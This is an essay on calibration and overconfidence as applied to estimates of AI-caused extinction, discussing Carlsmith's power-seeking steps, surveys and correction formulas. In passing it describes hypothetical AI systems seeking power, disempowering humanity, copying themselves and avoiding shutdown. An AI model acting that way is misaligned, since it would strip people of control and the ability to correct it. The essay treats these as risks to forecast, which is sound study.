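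Cosmos Institute cites Hájek to argue against estimates of AI-caused extinction. People can class such an extinction as a technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or a change in the nature of intelligence, and each class suggests a different probability. But if every event belongs to many classes, that alone can't disqualify estimates of extinction, since an insurer also has to choose a class. The insurer's plausible choices give similar answers, though, and next year's accidents will show which choice was better. For AI, the plausible choices give answers more than 1,000 times apart, and no later data will correct a bad choice in time.

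### Events and judgments

The classes so far all contain events, such as impacts, accidents and extinctions, but calibration research uses classes of judgments. A quiz that asks about the Sabines and the latitude of New York combines facts with nothing in common except that people stated how sure they were of them. Researchers could still measure those people's overconfidence without knowing how often any kind of event happens.

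We can therefore infer from measured overconfidence that extinction estimates are probably overconfident too, even without a track record of extinctions, as long as a credence in extinction resembles other credences. A kitchen scale that reads 5% too heavy for flour, apples and letters will probably read too heavy for a mineral that nobody has weighed before, provided the mineral isn't far too heavy for the scale. Critics who say that extinction is unlike an election haven't yet shown that people judge its probability differently.

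People can also group judgments in many ways. An estimate of a 3% chance that AI will cause extinction is a claim to be 97% sure that it won't, a long-range forecast, and often an expert's opinion about her own field. The results for the groups that researchers have scored would support adjusting the estimate in different directions.

| Group of judgments | What researchers found | Change to a 3% estimate |
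|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers people felt certain of | About 20% wrong | Raise it |
| Forecasts at 100% in IARPA's first tournament | 16% wrong | Raise it |
| 25-year forecasts of border changes | 3 points too low on average | Raise it |
| 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation | 6 points too high on average | Lower it |
| Intelligence analysts' forecasts | Underconfident | Lower it |

Requiring good calibration in every group does not avoid this problem. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) explains that no finite amount of data is enough to verify calibration for every possible way of dividing it up. Twenty judgments form more than a million groups. One of those groups consists of all the claims the person got wrong, and everyone looks terribly overconfident on it. Researchers therefore have to choose a group for some reason other than its results, most obviously that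 people formed the judgments in it in a similar way.

The class of events also matters when somebody tries to correct an extreme judgment. Suppose a forecaster feels that an event is almost impossible for half of the events that won't happen and 5% of those that will, so the feeling is a useful signal. The table shows how often events happen when she feels this way about them, on two sets of questions.

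| Questions | Share of all events that happen | Share that happen when she feels they are almost impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tournament questions | 10% | 1.1% |
| Questions about rare disasters | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Her skill is the same in both rows. If she learns from the tournament to write 1% whenever she has this feeling, she will be well calibrated there, but her estimates for disasters will be about 100 times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this kind of forecaster, who has an excellent record but greatly overestimates rare risks. If unprecedented disasters were more common than the events in tournaments, the same habit would make her disaster estimates too low.

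titotal describes a cruder version of the mistake. Someone who knows little about volcanoes has to estimate the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is around 1 in 14,000. Anyone who treats ignorance as a reason never to go below 5% will overestimate almost every rare event, however humble the rule sounds.

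Treating extinction estimates as part of a class of judgments answers the objection that extinction has no precedent, because people tend to be overconfident across many unrelated subjects. But it doesn't show how much to correct an estimate, and for very low estimates it may not even show in which direction. Someone who raises a 0.01% estimate because people are usually too sure of themselves is assuming that AI extinction isn't like the known threats, whose average in Freitas-Groff's table is even lower.

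For someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone, however, both kinds of class suggest a lower number. People who are nearly certain are usually too confident, and every average in that table is below 7%. That person can still argue that superhuman AI belongs in a class of its own, where extinction is the normal result, but then no past frequency supports the 99%, and the estimate depends entirely on how good the argument is.

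## How people arrive at a probability of AI-caused extinction

Critics also object that people form beliefs about AI-caused extinction differently from how they answer quiz questions, so the two kinds of judgment needn't contain the same error. Whether the critics are right depends on how people get their numbers. Some multiply the probabilities of several steps, some rely on a single argument they find nearly decisive, and many simply answer a survey question.

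### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith breaks the danger into six steps that would all have to happen by 2070. He estimates the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
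| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

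The last two steps could happen without anyone going extinct, so this is a broader outcome than the one the superforecasters estimated.

Small errors in the steps compound into a large error in the result. The table below shows the effect if every step is wrong by the same amount in the same direction (with the last step limited to 100%).

| Change to every step | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 points lower | 1.6% |
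| 5 points lower | 3.0% |
| No change | 5.1% |
| 5 points higher | 8.4% |
| 10 points higher | 12.7% |

Hardly anyone can tell a 40% chance from a 50% chance on questions like these, yet the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of eight. Errors would partly cancel if some steps were too high and others too low, but someone who is generally gloomy about AI will probably err in the same direction at every step. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He reports that his central estimate also moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He published the 5% figure in 2021 and had gone above 10% by May 2022. Raising each step by only about seven percentage points is enough to produce that change.

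The usual advice to moderate one's probabilities gives contradictory results here. If Carlsmith moved the probability of every step a third of the way towards 50%, so that 80% became 70% and 95% became 80%, the product would fall from 5.1% to 3.8%. If he moved only the final figure a third of the way towards 50%, it would rise to 20%. Quiz results can't show which correction is right, because quiz participants give one probability per question and don't multiply them.

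Other critics think that long chains of steps make the danger look too small, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. One problem is that people are reluctant to call anything 99% likely, so every extra step lowers the answer. Six steps at 95% each give 74%, and 20 give 36%, even if the person has no particular doubt about any of them.

People may also fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier steps had already happened. Suppose that stopping AI systems from seeking power is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, three later steps each have an 80% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step therefore has a 45% chance on its own, and multiplying the three gives 9%. But the chance that all three happen is 26%, because once the first has happened, the problem is probably hard, which makes the others more likely.

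Carlsmith accepts both worries and adds that the product of his probabilities leaves out some routes. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This is a weak check because he deliberately kept the versions consistent. Giving the long and short versions to different people would be a better test. He also points out that a shorter chain can hide how many separate things have to happen.

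Koriat and colleagues found that quiz participants mostly thought of reasons for the answer they had chosen. Carlsmith's method guards against this cause of error, because for most steps he explains why the step might be false. But he chose which reasons to list, and he suspects that detailed visions of the future generally turn out wrong. He also says that the people he discusses AI risk with are heavily selected for being worried about it. Their views could have made his estimate too high, and the number of steps could have made it too low, but the size of each effect is unknown.

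### One argument held to be nearly decisive

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, argue for a much higher figure in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds superhuman AI using anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. In their view, developers can't choose what such systems will want, because they train the systems rather than designing them in detail. Almost anything a system might want would be easier to get by taking the resources that humans need, and humans would lose the resulting conflict. This argument also has several steps, but someone who considers each step nearly certain will still get a high probability after multiplying them.

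The claim is conditional on someone building such an AI, so a person can be extremely confident in it and still have a moderate estimate of extinction. Someone who is 99% sure of the claim, and who thinks there is a 70% chance that anyone will build such an AI this century, should put extinction by this route at about 69%.

The argument itself could also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation of risk gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

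P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

A report might put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance that the catastrophe happens if the report is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

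The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument has a 90% chance of being sound and, if sound, makes extinction 99% likely. If it is flawed, other dangers might still leave a 20% chance of extinction. The overall probability is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 91%. The table applies the same 90% and 20% assumptions to other estimates.

| Probability if the argument is sound | Overall probability |
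|---|---|
| 99% | 91% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 0.01% | 2% |

Moderate estimates change little, while the lowest one rises by a factor of 200. A sceptic could fairly object that 20% is too high for the last row, because people who think extinction is nearly impossible usually have several reasons. Using 1% instead would give an overall probability of 0.11%, still about 11 times the original figure.

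The final probability depends on how likely the argument is to be flawed, and the evidence on that is indirect. Ord and colleagues cite a model which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They regard this as a minimum, since many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from two leading journals, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. If Yudkowsky and Soares's argument had only a 1% chance of being flawed, the 99% would fall to just 98.2%. But their argument is probably less reliable than a typical medical paper, because it concerns machines that don't exist yet and can't be checked by repeating an experiment.

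The 90% confidence in the argument is easier to assess if each kind of possible mistake is considered separately. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in an argument's general theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and in the calculations. Here the theory might be that capable planners tend to seek power, and the model might be that companies' training methods will produce such planners. Someone who is 95% sure of each, and sees no calculation that could be wrong, is about 90% sure of the argument.

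A second argument would help if it could be sound even if the first is flawed. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. Arguments for AI-caused extinction are rarely that independent, because most assume that capable systems would pursue goals that conflict with ours.

People who put extinction at 99% may reply that they have already allowed for mistakes in their reasoning. If so, applying the formula would count the same doubt twice. The formula is only for people who report what their argument implies without allowing for the chance that it fails, and an outsider often can't tell whether a published number includes that allowance. It is still fair to ask whether it does. Even if the argument would make extinction certain, a person who gives extinction a 20% chance without it has to be nearly 99% sure that the argument is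 sound to reach 99% overall.

Calibration quizzes show how often people are wrong across many unrelated questions, which doesn't help anyone estimate the chance that a particular argument about AI-caused extinction fails. Ignoring that chance is more like the mistake made by physicists whose error bars didn't account for faults they had overlooked in their experiments.

### Quick answers to surveys

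Many widely quoted figures come from people who may have thought about the question only briefly. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The question also covers outcomes in which AI takes control and leaves humans alive, so the answers aren't purely estimates of extinction.

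AI Impacts also used other versions of the question. One was limited to catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI systems, and another to the next 100 years (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Anyone quoting a figure from the survey needs to say which question it answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing, arguing that asking researchers about extinction in this way encourages worry about it.

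According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group assigned questions at random, and at least 95% of people who answered anything answered each type of question mentioning extinction. The answers therefore didn't come from only a few alarmed researchers, though worried researchers may have been more likely to start the survey. Many people who answer such questions also know little about the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. These experts' estimates may be much closer to quiz answers than Carlsmith's is.

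Who is surveyed can affect the average estimate more than any error in their judgment. Before a public event at Harvard where Soares spoke, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. People who attend a talk on AI risk are not typical, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also lists differences in wording, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and more than two years of AI progress as possible reasons for the gap between the audience's estimate and the survey's.

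The format of the question can matter even more. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, described a test on several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2% at first, but it fell to 1 in 30 million when the institute asked them again after showing them about eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities.

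That is a 600,000-fold drop. For extinction from any cause, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) reports a 750,000-fold change. By comparison, correcting a quiz answer from 90% to 75% divides the odds by three. The first format asked for a percentage and the second asked for odds, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the examples.

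The lower figure probably doesn't reflect what the public really believes. The second time, the median estimate for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1 in 15 million. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, which adds up to about 1 in 13 million over the same period. An impact wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, but it would be strange to believe that extinction from all causes is less likely than that one event. When the institute removed the least likely examples in later tests, several people chose the lowest number still on the list, so they may have meant only that the risk was very small.

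The 2% may be no more meaningful, because many people use "2%" to mean "unlikely". Superforecasters and experts are probably harder to influence, since they work with probabilities more often or already have a view. But when Karger gave the interview, the institute hadn't tried the second format on them, so nobody knew how much of the gap between 0.38% and 3% depended on how it had asked the question.

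Researchers can study how the format of a question affects estimates of tiny probabilities without waiting for 2100. They know roughly how many Americans die each year from lightning or bee stings, so they can ask about such deaths in different formats and see which gives the most accurate answers. Karger said that early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats work better than others. This research could show how to ask about tiny probabilities, but not whether the probability of extinction is tiny.

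Answers also depend on who is listening. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one person noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities for rapid AI progress to people who might be put off by high ones. Anonymous surveys should reduce this effect.

### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagreed about AI only because they had answered too quickly, a long discussion should lead them to agree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers, whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Open Philanthropy,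 which funded the project, recommended some of them.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read material on AI risk, and people from the two sides held video calls every two weeks in which they had to summarise each other's views. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change somebody's mind.

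The main question was whether AI would cause extinction, or a nearly complete and permanent collapse of civilisation, by 2100.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4, rather than because of anything the sceptics had said. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered theirs. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

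Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They had hoped to find that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030, but learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The question was whether independent testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the interview, Karger said that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. To be consistent, they would lower their estimate only to about 0.09% if it didn't.

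The groups agreed on more than their estimates of extinction risk suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. They disagreed much more about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

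The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave more weight to such arguments, and took as their starting point the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. These outlooks went with very different estimates of AI risk, much as views on deterrence predicted forecasts of nuclear war. The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so we can't tell from them how common either outlook is. But their disagreement barely changed after 80 hours of reading and argument.

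One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether people on their own side would change their minds. This could reflect group loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trusted their peers' reasoning and would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of important news. The study couldn't separate these explanations.

### Shared causes of error and new ones

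Some of these causes of error also operate in quizzes, but they don't all push estimates of extinction in the same direction.

| Cause | Also in quizzes? | Likely effect on extinction estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Giving too much weight to supporting reasons | Yes | Too high among the worried, too low among sceptics |
| Ignoring unknown flaws in one's reasoning | Partly | Too high near 100%, too low near 0% |
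| Multiplying many steps | No | Often too low, otherwise scattered |
| Wording and response format | Yes, but with much smaller effects | Scattered, sometimes by factors of thousands |
| General outlook | Hardly | At least one camp far off, with no sign of which |
| Relying on one's own group | Hardly | Too close to the group's view |

The adversarial collaboration is only weak evidence that people give opposing arguments too little weight when they estimate the probability of extinction. Participants knew the opposing arguments and barely changed their estimates, but the same would have happened if they had weighed the arguments fairly from very different starting points.

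Ignoring unknown flaws in an argument has a clearer parallel in the quiz studies. Someone who takes an argument's conclusion at face value hasn't allowed for a faulty premise, much as quiz participants who were certain and wrong hadn't allowed for a faulty memory. The size of the quiz participants' mistake can't carry over to estimates of extinction, because memories and arguments fail at different rates.

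A person's general outlook can make many of their estimates wrong in the same direction, which a quiz on unrelated facts can't reveal. If the world changes slowly, most of the concerned group's long-range estimates are probably too high, and if it doesn't, most of the sceptics' are too low. The average of the two groups' estimates wouldn't necessarily be close to the truth.

When people rely on the views of their own group, the effect is mainly to make agreement within that group weaker evidence. Ten safety researchers who all say 20%, or ten superforecasters who all say 0.1%, may represent far fewer than ten independent judgments.

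So the critics are right that there is no reason to expect a correction measured on quizzes to be the right size for these estimates. But they go too far if they conclude that careful reasoning protects people from overconfidence, since it didn't protect the physicists. Some causes of overconfidence on quizzes also affect beliefs about AI, which is some reason to distrust estimates close to 0% or 100%. These shared causes give almost no reason to raise or lower an estimate such as Carlsmith's 5%, because the errors most likely to affect it come from its chain of steps and the influence of the people he associates with.

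## How far overconfidence measured elsewhere should move an estimate of extinction

Suppose someone puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 95%, then learns that people are usually overconfident. Whether she should lower her estimate by one point or by 30 depends partly on how overconfident people are on average. It also depends on how much overconfidence varies from one kind of judgment to another, and it varies a lot.

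### The settings compared

| Type of judgment | Horizon | Feedback | Direction of error | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers | None | Usually none | Overconfident, but less so or underconfident on easy questions | (Basis for comparison) |
| Elections and sporting contests | Up to a month | Within weeks | Overconfident, about as much as on quizzes | Bias |
| Basketball games, judged by people who also took a quiz | Short | Prompt | Less overconfident than on the quiz | General boldness, but little skill |
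| Rain and temperature | About a day | Daily | Small, except in one format for temperature | Skill, to one temperature format but not the other |
| Tests after calibration training | None | During training | Less overconfident, or more underconfident | Correction, but only partly, and it sometimes did harm |
| Intelligence analysts' forecasts | Mixed | Rare | Underconfident | Not the quiz bias |
| World politics in IARPA's tournaments | Months | Regular scores | Slightly overconfident | Skill, to later questions of the same kind |
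| Physical constants | Years | Slow | Error bars too narrow | Bias |
| Energy and population | Years to decades | Slow | Ranges much too narrow | Bias, in a larger form |
| Nuclear proliferation | 5–25 years | Decades late | Estimates too high | Experts' skill, within their own field |
| Border changes | 5–25 years | Decades late | Estimates too low | No advantage for experts |
| Technology questions in the XPT | Up to three years | None while forecasting | Too low on AI, too high on climate technology | Superforecasters' lead over the public, but no lead over experts |
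| AI-caused extinction | To 2100 | None | Unknown | Unknown |

Overconfidence is the most common error in the table, and professionals show it as well as students. There is weaker evidence that skill carries over, and it comes mainly from questions with similar subjects and time horizons. Corrections for overconfidence carried over least well, because people who learned to be less confident often became less confident where they shouldn't have.

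The table also mixes overconfidence with a tendency to estimate consistently too high or too low, as happened with proliferation and borders. Making every estimate less extreme corrects overconfidence but can worsen that tendency.

### Treating yourself as a thermometer

Philosophers have discussed whether people should correct their beliefs in this way. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, White (2009) asked whether we should treat our own beliefs like thermometer readings, which deserve only as much trust as the thermometer does. He suggested, but did not defend, the rule that someone who concludes that a claim is true should give it a credence equal to the reliability they would have expected of their judgment beforehand.

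*Respecting All The Evidence* (Sliwa and Horowitz, 2015) illustrates White's rule with an anaesthetist called Anton. He works out which of two doses a patient needs and becomes highly confident that it is dose B. The hospital's chef then confesses to putting mind-altering mushrooms in Anton's breakfast, and tells him that doctors in his condition pick the right dose only 60% of the time. Under White's rule, Anton should now be 60% confident in dose B.

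It isn't enough for Anton to reply that he has done the calculation and can see that it is right. Christensen (2010) explains why in *Higher-Order Evidence*. He imagines taking a drug that makes 80% of people get simple logic puzzles wrong without noticing. Suppose he is immune and has solved a puzzle perfectly. If he argues that his answer is correct and so the drug can't have affected him, he is reasoning just like the drugged people who insist that they are immune. Christensen concludes that he has to set aside some of his reasons, even though they are conclusive.

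Someone who accepts that people are usually overconfident needs a reason to exempt her own estimate of extinction, such as a good record on similar questions. Finding the argument behind her estimate convincing is not enough, because overconfident people find their arguments convincing too.

### The objection that it ignores good evidence

Sliwa and Horowitz illustrate an awkward consequence of White's rule by giving Anton a colleague, Anna, who looks at the same medical evidence, wrongly concludes that dose A is right, and gets the same warning about mushrooms. Under the rule, Anton should be 60% confident in B and Anna 60% confident in A, and both are fully rational. The medical evidence strongly supports B, but it no longer makes any difference. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, argues that this makes it too easy to be rational, because in a very wide range of cases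 people would only have to match their confidence to their expected reliability, however badly they had reasoned.

Sliwa and Horowitz reply with a revised rule, under which a person should be 60% confident in whichever answer the evidence actually favours. By this rule, Anton is rational and Anna is not. But Anna can't follow it, because she doesn't know that she has misread the evidence. The rule also ignores how strong the evidence is, so Anton ends up at 60% whether the medical evidence alone would have justified 70% or 99%. Sliwa and Horowitz acknowledge this and leave open whether there is a better compromise.

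If Anton ignores the warning and stays highly confident about dose after dose, he will look back and think that he got nearly all of them right. He will conclude that the mushrooms never affected him, although he hasn't checked a single dose independently. A forecaster who gets no feedback can make the same mistake by counting her old arguments about AI as successes because she still agrees with them.

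In *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, Bradley (2025) thinks the competing rules answer different questions. White's rule suits a person who is deciding what to do next and takes her current judgments as given, while the revised rule suits a person with time to reconsider all the evidence. If he is right, the objection is a bigger problem for forecasters than for their readers. A reader who can't assess an argument about AI has little choice but to judge its conclusion by how reliable its author is, but the author should also recheck the argument.

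The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes another approach, which keeps more of the original evidence. A person who is 95% sure of a claim estimates how likely such a claim is to be true when she is 95% sure of it, and adopts that figure as her new confidence. Her evidence still matters because it made her 95% sure rather than 60%. Learning that she tends to be underconfident can also raise her confidence. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) extends the method to people who are unsure how reliable they are. If someone thinks the right figure for her 95% claims is equally likely to be 95% or 75%, she should settle on 85%.

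### Whose record, and on what?

None of these rules determines which track record to use. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* point out that reliability depends on the person, the claim, the occasion and the method. Nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of their reliability on even one claim, and for extinction there are no scored cases.

Any record therefore has to come from somewhere else, and the choice of record can determine the estimate. A superforecaster who puts AI-caused extinction at 0.38% is 99.62% sure that it won't happen. People who feel certain of quiz answers are right about 80% of the time. If he applied that figure to himself, his estimate of extinction would rise to 20%. If he instead used the record of people who predicted in past years that humanity would survive the next one, his estimate would fall to zero, because they were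 right every time. Both results are silly, but both come from adjusting confidence to match a track record, and that principle alone doesn't determine which class of judgments an extinction estimate belongs to.

### A simple correction formula

A formula makes it easier to see what different records would imply. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which spread out probabilities near 0 and 1:

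log-odds of the warranted probability = b × log-odds of the stated probability

If b is 1, the stated probability needs no correction. If b is below 1, the person is overconfident and her estimate should move towards 50%. If b is above 1, she is underconfident and it should move away from 50%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) measures the calibration of prediction markets with this formula plus a constant, which captures estimates that are too high or too low overall. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) uses the same formula and constant to correct forecasts from any source, human or machine.

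Some earlier results translate into values of b, but only roughly, because each comes from a single level of confidence or from an average. Quiz participants who say they are 90% sure are right about 75% of the time. The odds fall from 9 to 3, which halves their logarithm, so b is 0.5. In IARPA's first tournament, forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, which makes b about 0.75. The eight people who had read the research on overconfidence averaged 68.2% confidence and got 75% of their answers right, which makes their b about 1.4.

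Even on a single task, b can change. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which b for participants' judgments started at about 0.28 in all three conditions. By a later phase, it had risen to 0.55 in one condition and was 0.28 and 0.33 in the other two. A b of 0 would mean that people's judgments contained no information, so a low b can mean that people know very little rather than that they are boastful.

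The next table applies three illustrative values of b to some estimates of extinction. Nobody has measured b for this question. The last column averages the three results, for someone who thinks each value equally likely.

| Stated probability | b = 0.4 | b = 0.8 | b = 1.2 | All three equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 0.06% | 0.002% | 0.8% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 9.7% | 1.15% | 0.13% | 3.7% |
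| 3% (experts) | 20% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 9.1% |
| 95% | 76% | 91% | 97% | 88% |
| 99% | 86% | 98% | 99.6% | 94% |

With b at 0.8, an estimate of 95% falls only to 91%, while the superforecasters' 0.38% triples. Even with b at 0.4, the two estimates would be 76% and just under 10%, so people who held them would still disagree about most decisions. Anyone who has already allowed for their own overconfidence would be correcting for it twice by applying the formula.

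The formula is least trustworthy for the most extreme estimates. It leaves a stated probability of 100% unchanged whatever b is, although 16% of the forecasts at 100% in IARPA's tournament were wrong. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* leaves out contracts that traders consider nearly certain, because tiny price changes there change the log-odds greatly. A value of b measured on ordinary questions may therefore be a poor guide to adjusting an estimate such as 0.01%.

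### Moderate towards what?

The formula moves overconfident estimates towards 50%, which is an assumption, and it treats the two sides of the debate equally only if even odds are a fair starting point for the question. *Dissecting Bayes*, an experiment on how people estimate probabilities from samples, describes their distortions with a more general version, which allows any starting point:

log-odds of the warranted probability = b × log-odds of the stated probability + (1 − b) × log-odds of the starting point

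*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also measures an expert's bias relative to an adjustable baseline, so an expert who agrees with the baseline doesn't change the result.

The table below keeps b at 0.8 and changes only the starting point. The 6.7% and 0.005% are two of the averages that Freitas-Groff calculated from past cases. The first is for species that met a much more capable species, and the second is for known threats such as asteroids. Both cover 50 years, so they are only rough starting points for estimating extinction by 2100.

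| Stated probability | Starting from 50% | Starting from 6.7% | Starting from 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 1.15% | 0.68% | 0.16% |
| 3% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 0.85% |
| 95% | 91% | 86% | 59% |

Correcting for the same amount of overconfidence raises the superforecasters' estimate in one column and more than halves it in another. Research on calibration can't show which column's starting point is right. Someone who estimates 95% should lower that estimate in all three columns, by between four and 36 percentage points.

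Philosophers have found the same gap in White's rule. Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, argues that matching credence to reliability relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is. Suppose a woman correctly predicts whether an event will happen 90% of the time, both for events that happen and for those that don't. Out of 1,000 possible events of a kind that happens 1% of the time, she will correctly predict nine of the ten that happen and wrongly predict 99 of the 990 that don't. When she predicts that one of these events will happen, she therefore has only about an 8% chance of being right. Bradley notes that, even on Isaacs's view, the base rate can sometimes be ignored, for instance if the claim starts at 50% and the person is equally reliable whether it is true or false. For extinction, people disagree about whether the starting probability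 is 50%.

### Why more quiz data would hardly help

Someone who wants to correct an extinction estimate has to guess b for a setting that nobody has scored. The simplest approach is to treat it as another draw from the same spread as the settings in the comparison table. Suppose researchers have measured b in J settings. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true values across settings, and s the typical error in measuring any one of them. If the average of the measured values is the best guess for the next setting, the variance of the error in that guess is

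τ² + (τ² + s²)/J

Testing more people in each setting reduces only s. Studying more settings shrinks the whole second term, but the first τ² always remains. The table assumes, again for illustration, a τ of 0.3 and an s of 0.1 with 100 people per setting.

| Settings studied | People in each | Typical error in guessing the next b |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 0.327 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.324 |
| 24 | 100 | 0.307 |
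| Unlimited | Any number | 0.300 |

Testing a hundred times as many people improves the guess about overconfidence in extinction estimates by 1%. Another thousand quiz participants would make the figure for quiz overconfidence more precise, but it is already the most precisely known value in the comparison table. Testing people in a few new settings would help more, especially settings with long horizons, little feedback and answers that come from arguments.

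With six settings and an average b of 0.8, a range of two typical errors on either side of the average runs from about 0.15 to 1.45. Correcting an estimate of 95% could then give anything from 61% to 99%, and correcting one of 0.38% could give anything from 30% down to 0.03%. The true range would be wider, because researchers would also have to estimate τ from those six settings. People also differ within each setting, so correcting one person's estimate is riskier than correcting the median of a large group.

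The spread also changes the best single correction. If b is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2, its average is 0.8, and correcting with that average would raise an estimate of 0.38% to 1.15%. But correcting with each value separately and averaging the three results gives 3.7%, and almost nine tenths of that comes from the case where b is 0.4. For a very low estimate, the correction therefore depends much more on the chance that people are badly overconfident than on how overconfident they are on average.

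### Is extinction just another setting?

Researchers have found overconfidence in students, physicists and energy forecasters. Someone who knew only this should bet that people will be overconfident in the next setting too. This is the best argument for carry-over, and it holds even if estimating extinction risk is unlike answering quiz questions. Leaving an estimate unchanged also requires an assumption, that b is 1. This would mean that people are well calibrated on a question where they get no feedback, even though they have been overconfident on many easier ones.

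Those who argue this way must concede that the size of the correction is very uncertain, and that for low estimates even its direction depends on the starting point. Their evidence also comes from fewer independent settings than the comparison table suggests. For example, the same people made the 1997 forecasts about proliferation and borders, and several rows rely on similar general-knowledge questions.

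The best argument against carry-over is that extinction may not belong with these settings. Trials of a medicine on adults in ten hospitals predict fairly well how it will work on adults in an eleventh, but they are a much less reliable guide to how it will work on newborns, however large the trials were. Every scored setting had answers that people could eventually look up, and most had many separate questions, so a person's mistakes could partly cancel out. An estimate of extinction may rest on one argument or a single view of how the world works, and the best-known estimates come from people who stand out for holding extreme views. Adding more scored settings can't settle this objection, because they would all have answers that can be checked, unlike extinction.

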